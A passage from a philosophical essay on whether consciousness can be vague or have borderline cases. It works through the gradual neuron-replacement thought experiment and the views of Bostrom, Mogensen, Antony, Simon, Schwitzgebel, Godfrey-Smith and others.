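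On this view, the quantity of experience can change while its quality stays the same. Two copies of a headache are no more intense than one, but together they involve more pain.

Bostrom also argues in *Quantity of experience* that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. This can happen when a system runs a computation on unreliable parts, or when it is only partly true that the system runs the computation several times in parallel. For the second case, imagine two identical chips running the same program in step. Engineers gradually join their wires and circuits until there is one chip with parts twice as thick. At the start there are two computations and at the end there is one. If no particular join turns two into one, perhaps there are 1.7 computations at some stage and 1.3 at a later one.

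Mogensen reports that, when the idea is applied to neuron replacement, Joe's experience has the same quality as Dave's, but there is less of it. The uniforms look as red to Joe as they do to Dave, so Joe is right about them, and Chalmers's complaint about Joe's mistakes doesn't apply. Joe isn't a borderline case either. Dave has more experience than Joe in the same sense that there is more pain when more people are in pain.

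Mogensen objects that we also need to know what happens at the end of the series. If experience always keeps its quality as the quantity falls, Robot still has some quantity of Dave's experience and is therefore conscious. If experience keeps its quality until the last step and then disappears, the loss is sudden, and Bostrom doesn't object to Chalmers's dismissal of sudden loss.

A defender of Bostrom's idea could answer that the last step is small. If each of the hundred billion swaps removes an equal share of Dave's experience, the system just before Robot has a hundred-billionth of it left. The last swap therefore removes no more than any earlier one, so the law governing the quantity of experience needn't contain a jump.

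But the last system before Robot would still have a headache that throbs as hard as Dave's, because the quality of its experience hasn't changed. It would presumably feel exactly like the whole headache. Going from this to nothing looks like a small change only if we count the number of experiences, and it is hard to see why that should reassure anyone who can't believe consciousness would vanish suddenly.

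It is also unclear why replacing neurons would reduce the quantity of experience. Bostrom gets fractional quantities of experience from unreliable parts and partial parallelism, but the chips in the replacement series do the neurons' jobs perfectly, and replacing neurons doesn't create or merge any copies. To conclude that Joe has a smaller quantity of experience, we would have to assume that a chip contributes less than a neuron that does the same work. Someone who believes that experience depends only on computation would reject this assumption and conclude that Robot has as much experience as Dave.

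### Four possible endings

If Robot has no experience, we can ask two questions about the series. Can one system have less experience than another, because its experience is dimmer, less detailed or smaller in quantity? And are there borderline cases of having experience? The answers are independent, so there are four possible combinations.

| | No borderline cases | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
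| **Experience comes in degrees** | Experience can shrink step by step. There is an exact last conscious system, perhaps a barely conscious one. | Experience can shrink until it is indeterminate whether any is left. No system is determinately the last conscious one. |
| **Experience does not come in degrees** | Each system has either all of Dave's experience or none. The loss is sudden. | Some systems definitely have all of Dave's experience and others definitely have none. In between, it is indeterminate whether they have it, as in Mogensen's proposal. |

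Even if experience comes in degrees, a view without borderline cases still has an exact boundary between conscious and non-conscious systems. Suppose the strength of Dave's experience is 9 in the shortened series of ten systems, and that it falls by 1 at each swap. X9 then has a strength of 1 and X10, which is Robot, has a strength of 0, so X9 is the last conscious system. If we divide the decline into a hundred billion equal steps, there is still a last conscious system, with a hundred-billionth of Dave's strength of experience.

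Experience could decline smoothly and still end at a sharp boundary. A lamp that dims continuously and reaches zero at exactly noon has no last moment at which it is on, since there is always a later moment before noon, but noon is an exact boundary between on and off. The replacement series has a finite number of systems, so if each one either has experience or lacks it, and the first has it and the last doesn't, some conscious system comes immediately before an unconscious one.

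Even if consciousness comes in degrees, the last conscious system in the series need not be barely conscious. Someone can turn off a lamp with a dimmer at the wall while it is still bright. Experience could fade gradually from 9 to 5 and then vanish suddenly at the next swap, much as vividness does in the model by Sebastián and Martínez.

Schwitzgebel describes how an exact boundary of consciousness might fall among animals. One species of toad might be just barely conscious, while a nearly identical species falls slightly short. The first toad's experience might be so faint that losing it would hardly matter to the toad. But there would still be something it is like to be the first toad and nothing it is like to be the second, and a tiny difference between them would have to explain this.

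## Why do some philosophers hold that experience cannot be vague?

Some philosophers hold that experience cannot be vague because they cannot make sense of a creature halfway between having experience and having none. If they are right, Mogensen's suggestion that Joe might be a borderline case fails, and anyone who denies that Robot is conscious must accept that experience either fades or vanishes suddenly. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have developed this intuition into arguments about the concept of consciousness.

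### The light is either on or off

Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, collects several statements of the intuition that experience cannot be vague. Colin McGinn thought we could not conceive of a borderline case, since "either a creature definitely is conscious or it is definitely not". Chalmers asks in *The Conscious Mind* whether a mouse or a virus has experience, and says it isn't up to us to define the mouse's experience into or out of existence. David Papineau compares experience to a light, which is surely either on or not.

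Simon lists Searle among those who share this intuition, but names Papineau, Daniel Dennett and Berit Brogaard among those who think it misleads us. The comparison with a light is a weak argument by itself, since a heating element can be a borderline case of glowing.

Chin points out that nobody expects research to discover how few hairs a man must have to be bald, but we do expect science to find out whether octopuses are conscious, because we are inclined to think there is a fact to find. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness: Through the Looking Glass* raises the same issue about earthworms. The difficulty of deciding whether they are conscious could be due to their consciousness being indeterminate or to our being bad at deciding.

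The word "borderline" can hide this distinction. Chin calls octopuses, frogs, fish and some patients in a vegetative state borderline conscious, but he means only that we can't confidently say whether they are conscious. We judge other creatures by how closely their behaviour and brains resemble those of conscious humans, and an octopus resembles us closely in some respects but not in others. Someone could agree with all of this and still believe that the octopus is either conscious or not. Philosophers who defend sharpness deny only that the fact itself could be unsettled.

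Epistemicists think that every vague word has an exact cut-off, so they need a different way to describe the dispute. Schwitzgebel suggests they ask whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like a term from physics, such as "in the lowest energy state" for the electron in a hydrogen atom. Green shades into blue, but the electron's energy changes in jumps.

Defenders of sharpness accept that much about experience is vague, including whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. In a well-known puzzle, a row of coloured patches runs from red to orange, and each patch looks just like the next. It may be vague which patches look red, but a person looking at any of them is definitely having a visual experience. Simon therefore says the puzzle gives no evidence that it can be vague whether someone has any experience at all. Mogensen's proposal requires it to be vague whether Joe has any experience.

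### Imagining a borderline case from the inside

We can imagine that a garden snail feels something as it crosses a leaf, or that it feels nothing. When we try to imagine a case in between, we seem to end up with either a very simple experience, such as a vague sense of dampness, or no experience. As Schwitzgebel puts it, a half-something already seems to be a something. The same thing happens when we imagine waking from dreamless sleep. We imagine no experience before waking, and we imagine even confused, hazy first moments as experiences.

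Many people conclude from this that borderline consciousness is impossible, because they assume that if a borderline case were possible, we could imagine what it would be like to be in one. Schwitzgebel finds this reasoning tempting but thinks its standard is impossible to meet. To imagine a state from the inside is to imagine what it is definitely like, and a borderline state isn't definitely like anything. Rejecting borderline consciousness on these grounds is like refusing to believe that a shade can be only sort of green until it matches a sample of definite green.

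Dreamless sleep helps to show what is wrong with the assumption, because it is real even though nobody can imagine being in it. It isn't like anything, so we think about it from the outside, as a condition in which experience is missing.

A defender of sharpness can point out that we understand dreamless sleep perfectly well as the absence of something familiar, but we don't have an equally clear idea of a borderline case of experience. In a blog post, *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), Schwitzgebel admits that he conceives of such cases abstractly. He starts with clear cases of experience, such as feeling disoriented after waking, and clear cases of its absence, such as dreamless sleep, and then supposes that there is something between them.

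He thinks the idea could become more familiar if borderline states mattered in daily life, since we might then have an ordinary word for them and stop finding them strange. A good scientific theory could also help. Suppose we knew that a brain is definitely conscious when its global workspace reaches a certain size, and definitely not conscious when the workspace is 1,000 units smaller. We could then study how brains work when they are 360 or 742 units below the first size. People may have become comfortable with imaginary numbers in a similar way. A child can't picture 3*i* sheep, but she can learn to calculate with *i*, and physicists use it to state laws.

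One reader of the blog post objected that the definition of consciousness rules out vague experience. If being conscious means that there is something it is like to be you, then there is either something or nothing. Schwitzgebel answered that he defines consciousness by pointing to clear examples, and that defining art the same way wouldn't rule out borderline works of art. The word "something" doesn't guarantee a sharp boundary either. We might say that a county either has a mountain or doesn't, but if its highest ground is a large hill, it may be unclear which is true.

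Schwitzgebel's reply is convincing but limited. We should expect to be unable to imagine a borderline case from the inside whether or not any exist, so our failure is not evidence for or against them. He grants that it would be fair to demand that we imagine one if something about the nature of consciousness guaranteed that we could imagine every case. Antony and Simon both argue that if the concept of consciousness had borderline cases, our grasp of the concept ought to include a grasp of them.

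### Antony's argument from the concept

Michael Antony (2008), in *Are Our Concepts conscious state and conscious creature Vague?*, sets out four conditions we must meet to conceive of borderline cases of anything. He argues that we can't meet all of them for conscious states, and he extends this conclusion to conscious creatures.

According to Schwitzgebel's summary, Antony thinks that a person who has mastered a vague concept can conceive of clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases. To conceive of the borderline cases, she must be able to imagine a series in which some part or property changes gradually. With baldness, she can imagine a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the man before him, and see why the men in the middle are borderline.

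Antony can't find anything that underlies consciousness the way amount of hair underlies baldness. Two candidates are having a point of view and having qualia, but any creature with either is already conscious, so neither can vary gradually from creatures that aren't conscious to creatures that are. The other candidates are physical or functional, such as the number of living neurons or the complexity of a creature's brain. Antony rejects these because our concept of consciousness is neutral between theories. Someone who believes that consciousness belongs to an immaterial soul has the same concept as someone who believes it is a brain process, so the concept itself can't connect consciousness to an amount of brain tissue.

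The replacement series illustrates his point. The number of living neurons falls at each step from Dave to Robot, just as the amount of hair falls along the row of men. But we can't learn just from understanding the word "conscious" that losing neurons brings a system closer to being unconscious. Chalmers understands the word as well as his opponents do, yet he denies that losing neurons has this effect.

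Simon reaches the same conclusion as Antony, but he thinks Antony's argument fails. Taken literally, he says, Antony's conditions require only that clear cases, borderline cases and non-cases have something in common, and any things meet this condition, since they all exist. Antony seems to mean that a thing's position on some scale must explain whether it is a clear case, a borderline case or neither. Simon reports Brogaard's objection that this stronger condition is too strict, because it would stop "bald" from being vague. She presumably means that baldness depends on the thickness and arrangement of a man's hair as well as the amount, so no single scale explains every case.

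Simon also questions Antony's claim that our concept of consciousness leaves out everything physical or functional, which depends on a guess about how the mind stores concepts. Someone might think that a conscious being must, by definition, have a fairly complex organization, even though a being with that organization could lack experience. The concept would then be connected to a scale of complexity, from a pebble up to a person, and might meet Antony's conditions after all.

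Schwitzgebel objects differently. He is willing to suppose that nobody fully masters a vague concept without a good sense of its borderline cases, and that we have no such sense for consciousness. So either the concept isn't vague or we haven't fully mastered it, and he chooses the second. People in 1500 understood gold and life poorly, but their words still referred to real things. They might have thought that there were many borderline cases between lead and gold, and that everything was either alive or not. In fact, gold has a fairly sharp boundary, since it is the element with 79 protons, and life doesn't.

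Antony considers a similar objection, that our inability to introspect borderline conscious states is the only reason we can't imagine them. He replies that a failure of introspection doesn't show that the boundary is vague, and repeats that imagining the boundary means imagining what the states near it are like. His first point is true, but Schwitzgebel never offers the failure as evidence of vagueness. His second point again requires us to imagine what those states are like, which nobody can do.

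The two philosophers may disagree less than they seem to. Antony allows that our concept of consciousness might one day change, as he thinks the concept of life has changed since 1750, when people would not have recognised viruses as borderline cases. In an earlier paper, *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), he argues that if our present concept is sharp, and is correct to be sharp, then common versions of several familiar theories of consciousness, including the identity theory, are false. Both conditions are needed, and an argument about how we think can at most establish that the concept is sharp. Someone who asks whether Joe feels anything is asking about Joe rather than about our concept of consciousness.

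### Simon's argument step by step

Simon's argument doesn't depend on how the mind stores concepts. In outline, it goes like this:

1. For every borderline case of any word, there is a description that shows competent speakers why the case is borderline.
2. Zombies, meaning physical duplicates of us without experience, are conceivable.
3. So no physical or functional description can show that something is a borderline case of "conscious".
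4. No description in terms of experience can do it either.
5. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

In the first step, Simon is referring to what he calls positive characterizations, descriptions that in the right context show a competent speaker why a case is borderline. "5 feet 10" can do this for "tall", and "earns roughly $200,000 a year" can do it for "rich". "Is a borderline case of 'tall'" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't show why the case is borderline.

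Simon supports this step with the idea that speakers can be sensitive to vagueness. He uses an example from Saul Kripke, who considered the possibility that nothing about our use of "plus" determines whether we mean addition or some odd operation that agrees with addition on every sum we have ever done. The answer to "67 plus 58" would then be indeterminate. But most of us wouldn't call "plus" vague, because we couldn't reasonably expect an ordinary speaker to notice the problem. By contrast, anyone who knows how to use "tall" can recognize a man of borderline height as a hard case.

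Simon thinks that rules of usage tell us how to treat borderline cases. They might tell us to withhold judgment, to be careful about the inferences we draw, or to watch for changes in what we are comparing the case with. Theories of vagueness disagree about the right treatment, and he doesn't choose between them. On a positive characterization, a case is borderline partly because this treatment is appropriate.

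Simon requires only that the correct rules, whatever they are, connect the description to the treatment. Speakers don't have to know all of them. Suppose a glass contains 75 percent water and 25 percent of another substance that looks and tastes the same. If "water" means anything watery, this is clearly a glass of water, but if it means the particular substance that fills our lakes, the glass may be a borderline case. Reasonable people can disagree about which meaning is correct.

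The second step is only that zombies are conceivable. Simon takes this to mean that someone who knew all the physical facts about the world could not deduce by reasoning alone that anything in it was conscious. Chalmers goes on to argue that zombies are therefore possible, in the sense that they involve no contradiction, and that physicalism is false. Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but reject Chalmers's further steps, which Simon's argument doesn't need.

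The third step is the centre of the argument, and it is easiest to follow by comparing two pieces of reasoning. The first is about Al, who is 5 feet 10:

- Al is 5 feet 10.
- When we believe that someone is 5 feet 10, it is appropriate to treat the question of whether he is tall as borderline.
- Suppose this treatment is appropriate only for real borderline cases.
- So Al is a borderline case of "tall".

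Now take X6 from the shortened replacement series, a system with chips in place of five of its nine neurons. If this description were a positive characterization, we could reason in the same way:

- X6 has chips in place of five of its nine neurons.
- When we believe this about a system, it is appropriate to treat the question of whether it is conscious as borderline.
- Suppose this treatment is appropriate only for real borderline cases.
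- So X6 is a borderline case of "conscious".

A borderline case of "conscious" is not definitely without experience. So if the second line of the reasoning about X6 were a rule for using "conscious", we could work out from that rule and a physical fact about X6 that X6 is not definitely a zombie. Simon argues that nobody can work this out if zombies are conceivable. The second line therefore can't be a rule for using "conscious", and the same goes for any other physical or functional description.

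Our hesitation about whether X6 is conscious doesn't make the second line true. We may hesitate only because we don't know the answer, as we would about whether a coin in a closed box shows heads.

Simon argues that even someone who had mastered every rule for using the word "conscious" and knew every physical fact would be unable to deduce that anyone was conscious, because the rules hardly connect the word to anything physical. He calls this the Deep Gap Principle. It goes further than the claim that zombies are conceivable, though he thinks the reasons for accepting one are reasons for accepting the other. An opponent might object that we can't deduce who is conscious only because we don't know all the rules, just as we can't deduce facts about water from physical facts alone without knowing which substance "water" refers to. Simon answers that we know how to use "conscious" and are still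 puzzled.

If Simon is right, most of the usual examples of borderline consciousness are unconvincing. They describe a signal that is almost strong enough to spread through the brain, the changes in a person's neurons as she falls asleep, the nervous systems of fish and slugs, or the responses of patients in a vegetative state. Someone could know any of these descriptions in full and still wonder whether there is definitely no experience, so the descriptions can't show that a case is borderline.

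### Descriptions in terms of experience

Simon can't use zombies to rule out descriptions that mention experience, because such a description could imply that a creature isn't a zombie. He sorts the descriptions of this kind that he knows of into groups and argues that each group fails.

Some descriptions of a case give no information except that it is borderline. "A borderline case of 'conscious'" is a clear example, but others are less direct. Suppose that consciousness *is* an oscillation of neurons at roughly 40 cycles per second, and that a certain brain is a borderline case of "roughly 40". It would then seem to follow that the brain is a borderline case of consciousness. But this follows from the logic of the description rather than from a rule for using "conscious", so Simon doesn't count the description as a positive characterization.

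Other attempts to describe a borderline case of consciousness rely on the vagueness of another word, such as "pain". Suppose a person definitely feels either pain or nothing at all, but it is vague which. She would be a borderline case of consciousness, whereas someone who can't tell a pain from a tickle is definitely conscious. But to explain why her case is borderline, we would need to describe someone who is borderline between pain and no experience, which is as hard as describing borderline consciousness in the first place.

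Other proposed borderline cases rely on our uncertainty. In Tye's example, a person listens to quieter and quieter sounds until she can't tell whether she heard one. Another is the state between sleeping and waking, which Italians call *dormiveglia*. Others are philosophical puzzles that seem to have no answer, such as whether an experience could last for only an instant. Simon accepts that some of these might be borderline cases of consciousness. But each description is also consistent with a sharp boundary that we can't locate, so none shows why the case would be borderline. Tye's listener may have definitely heard the last sound even though she can't tell whether she did.

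This part of the argument is less secure than the part about zombies. Simon admits that he has no general principle that rules out every description involving experience, and that he has only answered the candidates other philosophers have proposed. He also allows an exception for Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only how matter is structured and behaves, and that matter also has an inner nature, which explains consciousness. If this view is right, we might one day have concepts of this inner nature, and those concepts might show us borderline cases that we can't recognise now. Simon thinks the view is very speculative and accepts the exception.

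### Must every borderline case be recognizable?

People who find zombies inconceivable can reject Simon's second step. Chalmers can't, because his other arguments rely on zombies being conceivable. Schwitzgebel doesn't challenge the second step either, so his dispute with Simon is about the first step and what follows from the conclusion.

The first step fits "tall", "rich" and "orange" well, but it less clearly fits words whose boundaries depend on what the world turns out to contain. If consciousness is an oscillation at roughly 40 cycles per second, a brain at a borderline frequency would seem to be a borderline case of consciousness, even though we could not learn this from any rule for using the word. Simon has a good reason to deny that this description of the brain is a positive characterization. But someone who accepts the oscillation claim will say that the brain is borderline anyway,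 and that the first step is therefore false.

Simon can reply that this believer assumes consciousness could be a vague physical property, which is what his argument is meant to rule out. The believer can answer that the first step of Simon's argument assumes the opposite, that a word can have borderline cases only if its rules help create them. Examples such as heights and incomes can't settle this, because both sides agree about them.

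Simon mentions in a note that the believer might mean only that the definite cases match, so that a brain is definitely conscious if and only if it is definitely oscillating at roughly 40 cycles per second. A brain at a borderline frequency would then not be definitely conscious, but it could definitely lack experience rather than be a borderline case. A borderline frequency implies borderline consciousness only if the two properties match in the unclear cases too.

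Simon argues only that "conscious" isn't vague. He leaves open whether it might be indeterminate in some other way, as "plus" would be in Kripke's example. Mogensen needs only that there is no fact about whether Joe has Dave's experience. Simon's argument would not rule this out if the indeterminacy came from something that ordinary speakers could not be expected to notice.

Geoffrey Hall criticizes both Antony and Simon in *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2023). Schwitzgebel says that Hall's objections are very different from his own and mainly concern the logic of vagueness and the relation between vagueness and knowledge. Each of us knows for certain that he is conscious, but this doesn't show that consciousness must be sharp. A man with a full head of hair also knows for certain that he isn't bald, even though baldness has borderline cases. Certainty about a clear case doesn't show whether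 there are unclear ones, and a borderline creature would not definitely be in a position to know anything about its own experience.

### From the concept to experience itself

Even if our concept of consciousness has no room for borderline cases, experience might have them. Schwitzgebel thinks Antony and Simon both move too quickly from our inability to describe borderline cases to concluding that there probably aren't any. Simon partly anticipates this objection when he criticizes Antony's example of life. He points out that we might one day start using "conscious" for a different, vaguer concept, but we might also discover that the word was vague all along. He takes the second possibility seriously, though he thinks it would require concepts of a kind we don't have.

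One argument relies on the claim that our concept of experience shows us what experience really is. Property dualists hold that experience is something over and above the physical. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that if they also think vagueness comes from language, they must accept that it is never vague whether a thing is conscious. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, a person who grasped the nature of consciousness just by having the concept should be able to work out by reflection every acceptable way of making the word "conscious" precise. We can easily list some ways of making "heap" precise by naming different numbers of grains, but nobody seems able to do this for "conscious" without bringing in facts about brains.

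Goff's argument is awkward for Chalmers, who is a property dualist. Chalmers found it hard to believe that a few molecules could make the difference between rich experience and none. Goff argues that if experience is sharp and only some large objects have it, a slight change to a single particle could determine whether an object has experience. He finds this deeply implausible too, and his alternative is panpsychism. But the change might only be from a faint experience to none, which Chalmers seems able to accept.

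Schwitzgebel doubts that having a concept reveals so much. Introspection is imperfect, and it doesn't reveal how experience relates to the brain. Even if we knew the essence of something, we might not know its borderline cases. We know that gold has 79 protons, but this doesn't settle whether an atom counts as gold if its protons are somehow held at various distances from one another. And even if we know our own experiences very well, that knowledge covers only the ones we attend to. Borderline cases might be rare, occur only in other animals, or disappear from view whenever we try to attend to them.

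Peter Carruthers gives a reason to think that the intuition that consciousness is either present or absent may hold for us but not for other animals. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he agrees that any mental state of his own is either conscious or not. He thinks this is because human brains either broadcast information widely or don't. But the minds of other animals resemble ours in some ways and not in others, and the way we apply the concept of consciousness to ourselves doesn't determine how close the resemblance has to be. He concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious. His view depends on the claim that consciousness is just a kind of broadcasting, which neither Chalmers nor most defenders of sharpness would accept.

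Schwitzgebel credits Ryan McElhaney with another worry, that clear cases of consciousness may not differ in how close they are to the borderline. This worry doesn't depend on imagining anything from the inside. Two men can both be definitely bald while the one with more hair is closer to the borderline. But my headache and my view of the garden are both definitely conscious, and neither seems closer than the other to being unconscious. If no clear case is closer to the borderline than any other, it is hard to see how a series of cases could approach it.

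Schwitzgebel offers two answers. The first is that some vague words have clear cases that are all equally clear. A bus and a bicycle are both clearly vehicles, and neither seems closer to the borderline, while a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline vehicle. The second is that some definite experiences may be closer to the borderline because they are less vivid, or because less of the brain has access to them. Schwitzgebel prefers not to rest his case on the second answer. The first also suits Mogensen better, because he wants Joe to be a borderline case of an experience exactly as vivid as Dave's, and the second would do little to support that.

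Schwitzgebel concedes that our inability to describe borderline consciousness clearly might justify doubting that it exists, if we had no good reason to believe in it and no explanation for that inability. He thinks we can explain the inability, because we keep asking what such states would be like and the science of consciousness is still immature. He also thinks the gradual variation among brains and animals gives us good reason to believe in borderline consciousness.

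## Why do others hold that there must be borderline cases?

Schwitzgebel's main reason for believing in borderline consciousness is that every alternative looks worse. He thinks there are only four possible answers to the question of which things are conscious:

- Nothing is conscious (eliminativism).
- Everything is conscious (panpsychism).
- Some things are determinately conscious, everything else is determinately not, and a sharp line divides them. He calls this saltation, meaning a leap.
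- Some things are neither determinately conscious nor determinately not conscious.

He rejects eliminativism, panpsychism and saltation, and concludes that there are borderline cases. His argument is meant for people who accept what he calls mainstream naturalism, roughly the view that experience is, or arises from, ordinary biological or functional processes.

He had already applied the reasoning to animals in his blog post *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), where one of the options was that only humans are conscious. Because humans evolved from earlier species, that option still requires either a sharp line or a gray area somewhere in our ancestry. A sharp line would fall perhaps between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*.

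### Everything or nothing

Most people are sure that a lone electron feels nothing, but Schwitzgebel gives this little weight because he expects the truth about consciousness to be strange. He objects that most panpsychists must still draw a line between combinations of particles that are conscious and combinations that aren't. Suppose every electron is conscious. Do an electron in your thumb and an electron on the moon together make up a third conscious thing? If every combination of particles is conscious, then each particle in your body belongs to so many conscious systems that their number has about 10⁷⁹ digits. If only some combinations are, the boundary between them and the rest is either sharp or vague.

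Eliminativists think the concept of experience may fit nothing because it contains too many false assumptions, such as that experiences are immaterial. Schwitzgebel answers that they still need a word for the ordinary psychological property that people have when they feel a pinch and lack when they adjust their balance without noticing. That property will also have either a sharp or a vague boundary. This is reasonable, but it helps him less than it may seem to, because someone who thinks experience is sharp can agree that some other psychological property is vague.

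### Vague physical grounds

Like the amount of hair on a man's head, the processes that scientists and philosophers propose as the basis of experience vary by degrees:

| Proposed basis of experience | What comes in degrees |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting information across the brain | How many other processes can use the information, and for how long |
| Feedback loops between brain areas | How strong the feedback is, and how much of the brain takes part |
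| Neurons firing in rhythm at about 40 cycles per second | How close the rhythm is to 40, and how many neurons keep to it |
| Flexible learning | How flexible the learning is, and how long a memory trace lasts |
| Representing one's own mental states | How detailed the representations are |

If a creature is conscious when enough information reaches enough of its brain, "enough" presumably has no exact meaning. Schwitzgebel sees no support in any of these theories for an exact cut-off. So if experience is one of these processes, and each has borderline cases, experience has them too.

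None of this is enough to make Joe a borderline case. The chips in his head broadcast the same information as the neurons they replaced, take part in the same loops and keep the same rhythm. If experience depends only on processes like these, Joe and Robot are as clearly conscious as Dave. The replacement series contains borderline cases only if experience depends on something the replacement removes, such as living tissue. In that case Schwitzgebel's reasoning applies, because "having enough living neurons" is as vague as "having enough hair". He thinks we should expect borderline cases wherever tiny steps lead from a conscious system to one that isn't, unless we have evidence of an abrupt change in the right place.

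Antony argues in the opposite direction, that if our concept of consciousness is sharp and correct, common versions of familiar theories must be false. These include the identity theory, on which experiences are brain processes, and functionalism, on which experiences are states defined by what they do. Such theories usually involve complex properties, which have unclear cases, like the brain that oscillates at a borderline frequency.

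Denying that experience is physical doesn't by itself avoid the problem. If a dualist says that experience is a separate thing that always accompanies neurons firing together at about 40 cycles per second, she has no exact answer about the borderline brain either. Antony's conclusion covers only dualists who link experience to complex physical or functional properties, so it doesn't apply to a dualist who links it to something simple.

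Antony and Schwitzgebel therefore agree that a vague basis and a sharp boundary don't fit together, but they draw different conclusions. Schwitzgebel admits that someone convinced that experience is sharp could reject naturalism instead. In his blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), he explains that he wouldn't, because he thinks the argument for vagueness is about as strong as ordinary materialism, while our failure to conceive of borderline cases is only initial evidence against them. This won't persuade Chalmers, who rejects materialism for other reasons.

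### The gradual evolution of experience

Nervous systems evolved slowly, so if experience depends on them, it presumably arose slowly too. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues that there must then have been stages at which experience was partly present and partly absent. If brains had changed smoothly while experience suddenly switched on, that would look like dualism. He accepts that an abrupt biological change could have produced a sudden start without dualism, but thinks we should first try to make sense of a gradual one.

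Godfrey-Smith's history begins with single cells, which already sense their surroundings and respond in ways that serve them. *Hydra*, a small relative of the jellyfish, has four separate nerve nets, each with its own job. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but uses some of them to allow for the effects of its own movements on its senses. In worms, insects and vertebrates, patterns of activity linked to behaviour spread across the whole brain, and sight, touch and the animal's internal state can all influence them. Godfrey-Smith thinks that something like a subject with a point of view took shape as these features accumulated. He presents this history as provisional, and some stages of it are controversial, but it is hard to identify a single step at which experience would have begun.

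Godfrey-Smith compares experience with life, which biologists now explain as a cluster of capacities, such as metabolism and reproduction. Viruses have some of these capacities but not others. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen had argued that a creature either has a subjective point of view or doesn't, just as a country either is or isn't a member of the United Nations. Godfrey-Smith replies that a point of view can become more or less definite.

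His view doesn't imply that plants and bacteria are conscious. As he points out, saying that height comes in degrees doesn't make many more people tall. The gradual change could have happened late, for example only among mammals, if experience depends on sophisticated abilities.

Gradual evolution by itself doesn't require borderline cases, though. Experience could have begun in an animal like Schwitzgebel's barely conscious toad and then grown richer. Godfrey-Smith needs the further claim that "having experience" is like "being alive", and he supports it mainly by comparing the two and by arguing that our intuitions about sharpness are unreliable.

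The evolutionary argument has had some effect even on McGinn, who thought borderline conscious creatures were inconceivable. In *Consciousness and Evolution*, he writes that if evolution is gradual, there must have been a stage between creatures without consciousness and creatures with it. He calls this stage "semi-conscious", but wonders whether the idea of a semi-conscious mind is contradictory.

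### Could consciousness arrive like ice?

Consciousness might arrive all at once even though brains vary gradually, just as water changes little while it cools and then freezes. Schwitzgebel answers that many of water's properties change together when it freezes. For example, you can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness arrived in this way, we should expect memory, attention and brain activity to change abruptly at the same moment.

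Sometimes many things do change together, as when a person wakes up. But experience doesn't begin at waking, because people also have experiences in dreams, which they report from several stages of sleep. Some people apparently remain conscious under a general anaesthetic, and the brain networks involved don't all change together. There seems to be no moment in the development of a fetus or infant when everything changes at once, and the abilities of other animals form roughly a continuum. Schwitzgebel accepts that abrupt changes, such as those in the vowel experiments, may be typical of the human brain, but a defender of a sharp boundary has to rule out every exception.

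She could instead say that consciousness changes abruptly while everything else changes slowly. Schwitzgebel objects that this separates consciousness from the processes meant to explain it, and from the reports and brain activity we use as evidence of it. It would also mean that consciousness makes very little difference to what anyone does.

These are serious drawbacks, but anyone who thinks Robot has no experience has already accepted them. Memory, attention and reports stay the same all the way from Dave to Robot, so experience can't end with a noticeable change in any of them. Schwitzgebel's objection is therefore much stronger against a sharp line in sleep or among animals than against one in the replacement series.

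### A penny's worth of experience

The change at a sharp boundary could also be tiny. Schwitzgebel compares this to money: some people have a million dollars and others have $1.50, but having any money is different from having none. He credits Charles Siewert with a similar example, in which a person's visual field shrinks to a small gray dot and then the dot disappears. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View. Because experience would change so little at the boundary, we shouldn't expect memory or attention to change there.

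His objection is that it is hard to find a creature with only the smallest possible amount of experience. Lizards have complex vision, so if they have visual experience at all, it presumably contains more than a dot. The same seems true of ants and snails. We would have to look for ever simpler systems, as Chalmers did when he suggested that even a thermostat might be conscious. A human brain waking from dreamless sleep also seems too complicated to produce only the minimum amount of experience.

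This assumes that a creature's experience roughly matches what its senses can do. Godfrey-Smith describes experiments suggesting that people sense and process a great deal without feeling anything, though he doesn't conclude that experience is as narrow as some researchers claim. If he is right about the experiments, a lizard might see a lot and experience very little of it. People who believe that experience fades during neuron replacement already expect such a mismatch, because they think a system near the end of the series would have all of Dave's visual abilities but only a speck of his experience.

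### Where borderline cases might be

Schwitzgebel suggests several candidates for borderline consciousness, though he doesn't insist on any of them. Which animals qualify depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. If consciousness requires representing one's own mind in a sophisticated way, social mammals and birds might be borderline. If it requires the kind of flexible learning that bees show, the borderline cases might include land snails and slugs. Humans might go through a borderline period as they develop from a fertilized egg into a newborn baby. People might also be borderline conscious as they fall asleep, go under an anaesthetic or recover from a brain injury.

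Other possible borderline cases are single experiences in people who are definitely conscious. People usually see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds before a masking pattern, and usually miss one shown for 30. At some duration in between, someone might be able to report the picture in answer to one question but not another. It might also be indeterminate whether you feel your shoes or hear the refrigerator hum while you attend to something else. In these cases, as with the missed vowels, the rest of the person's experience isn't in doubt, whereas Joe would have to be a borderline case as a whole, like the fetus.

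Borderline cases of consciousness might be unusually rare in human brains. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel compares the all-or-none ignition in Dehaene's version of the workspace theory to basketball, where it is usually clear whether the ball has gone through the hoop. But a snail, an octopus or an artificial system could have several loosely connected centres that share only some of their information, and borderline cases might then be common. If so, our own experience is a poor guide to whether such cases are possible.

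### What does the word "conscious" refer to?

Papineau also thinks that some questions about consciousness have no answer, but for a different reason. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he argues that science will never identify one particular material property as the property of being conscious, because our concepts of experience are too vague to pick one out.

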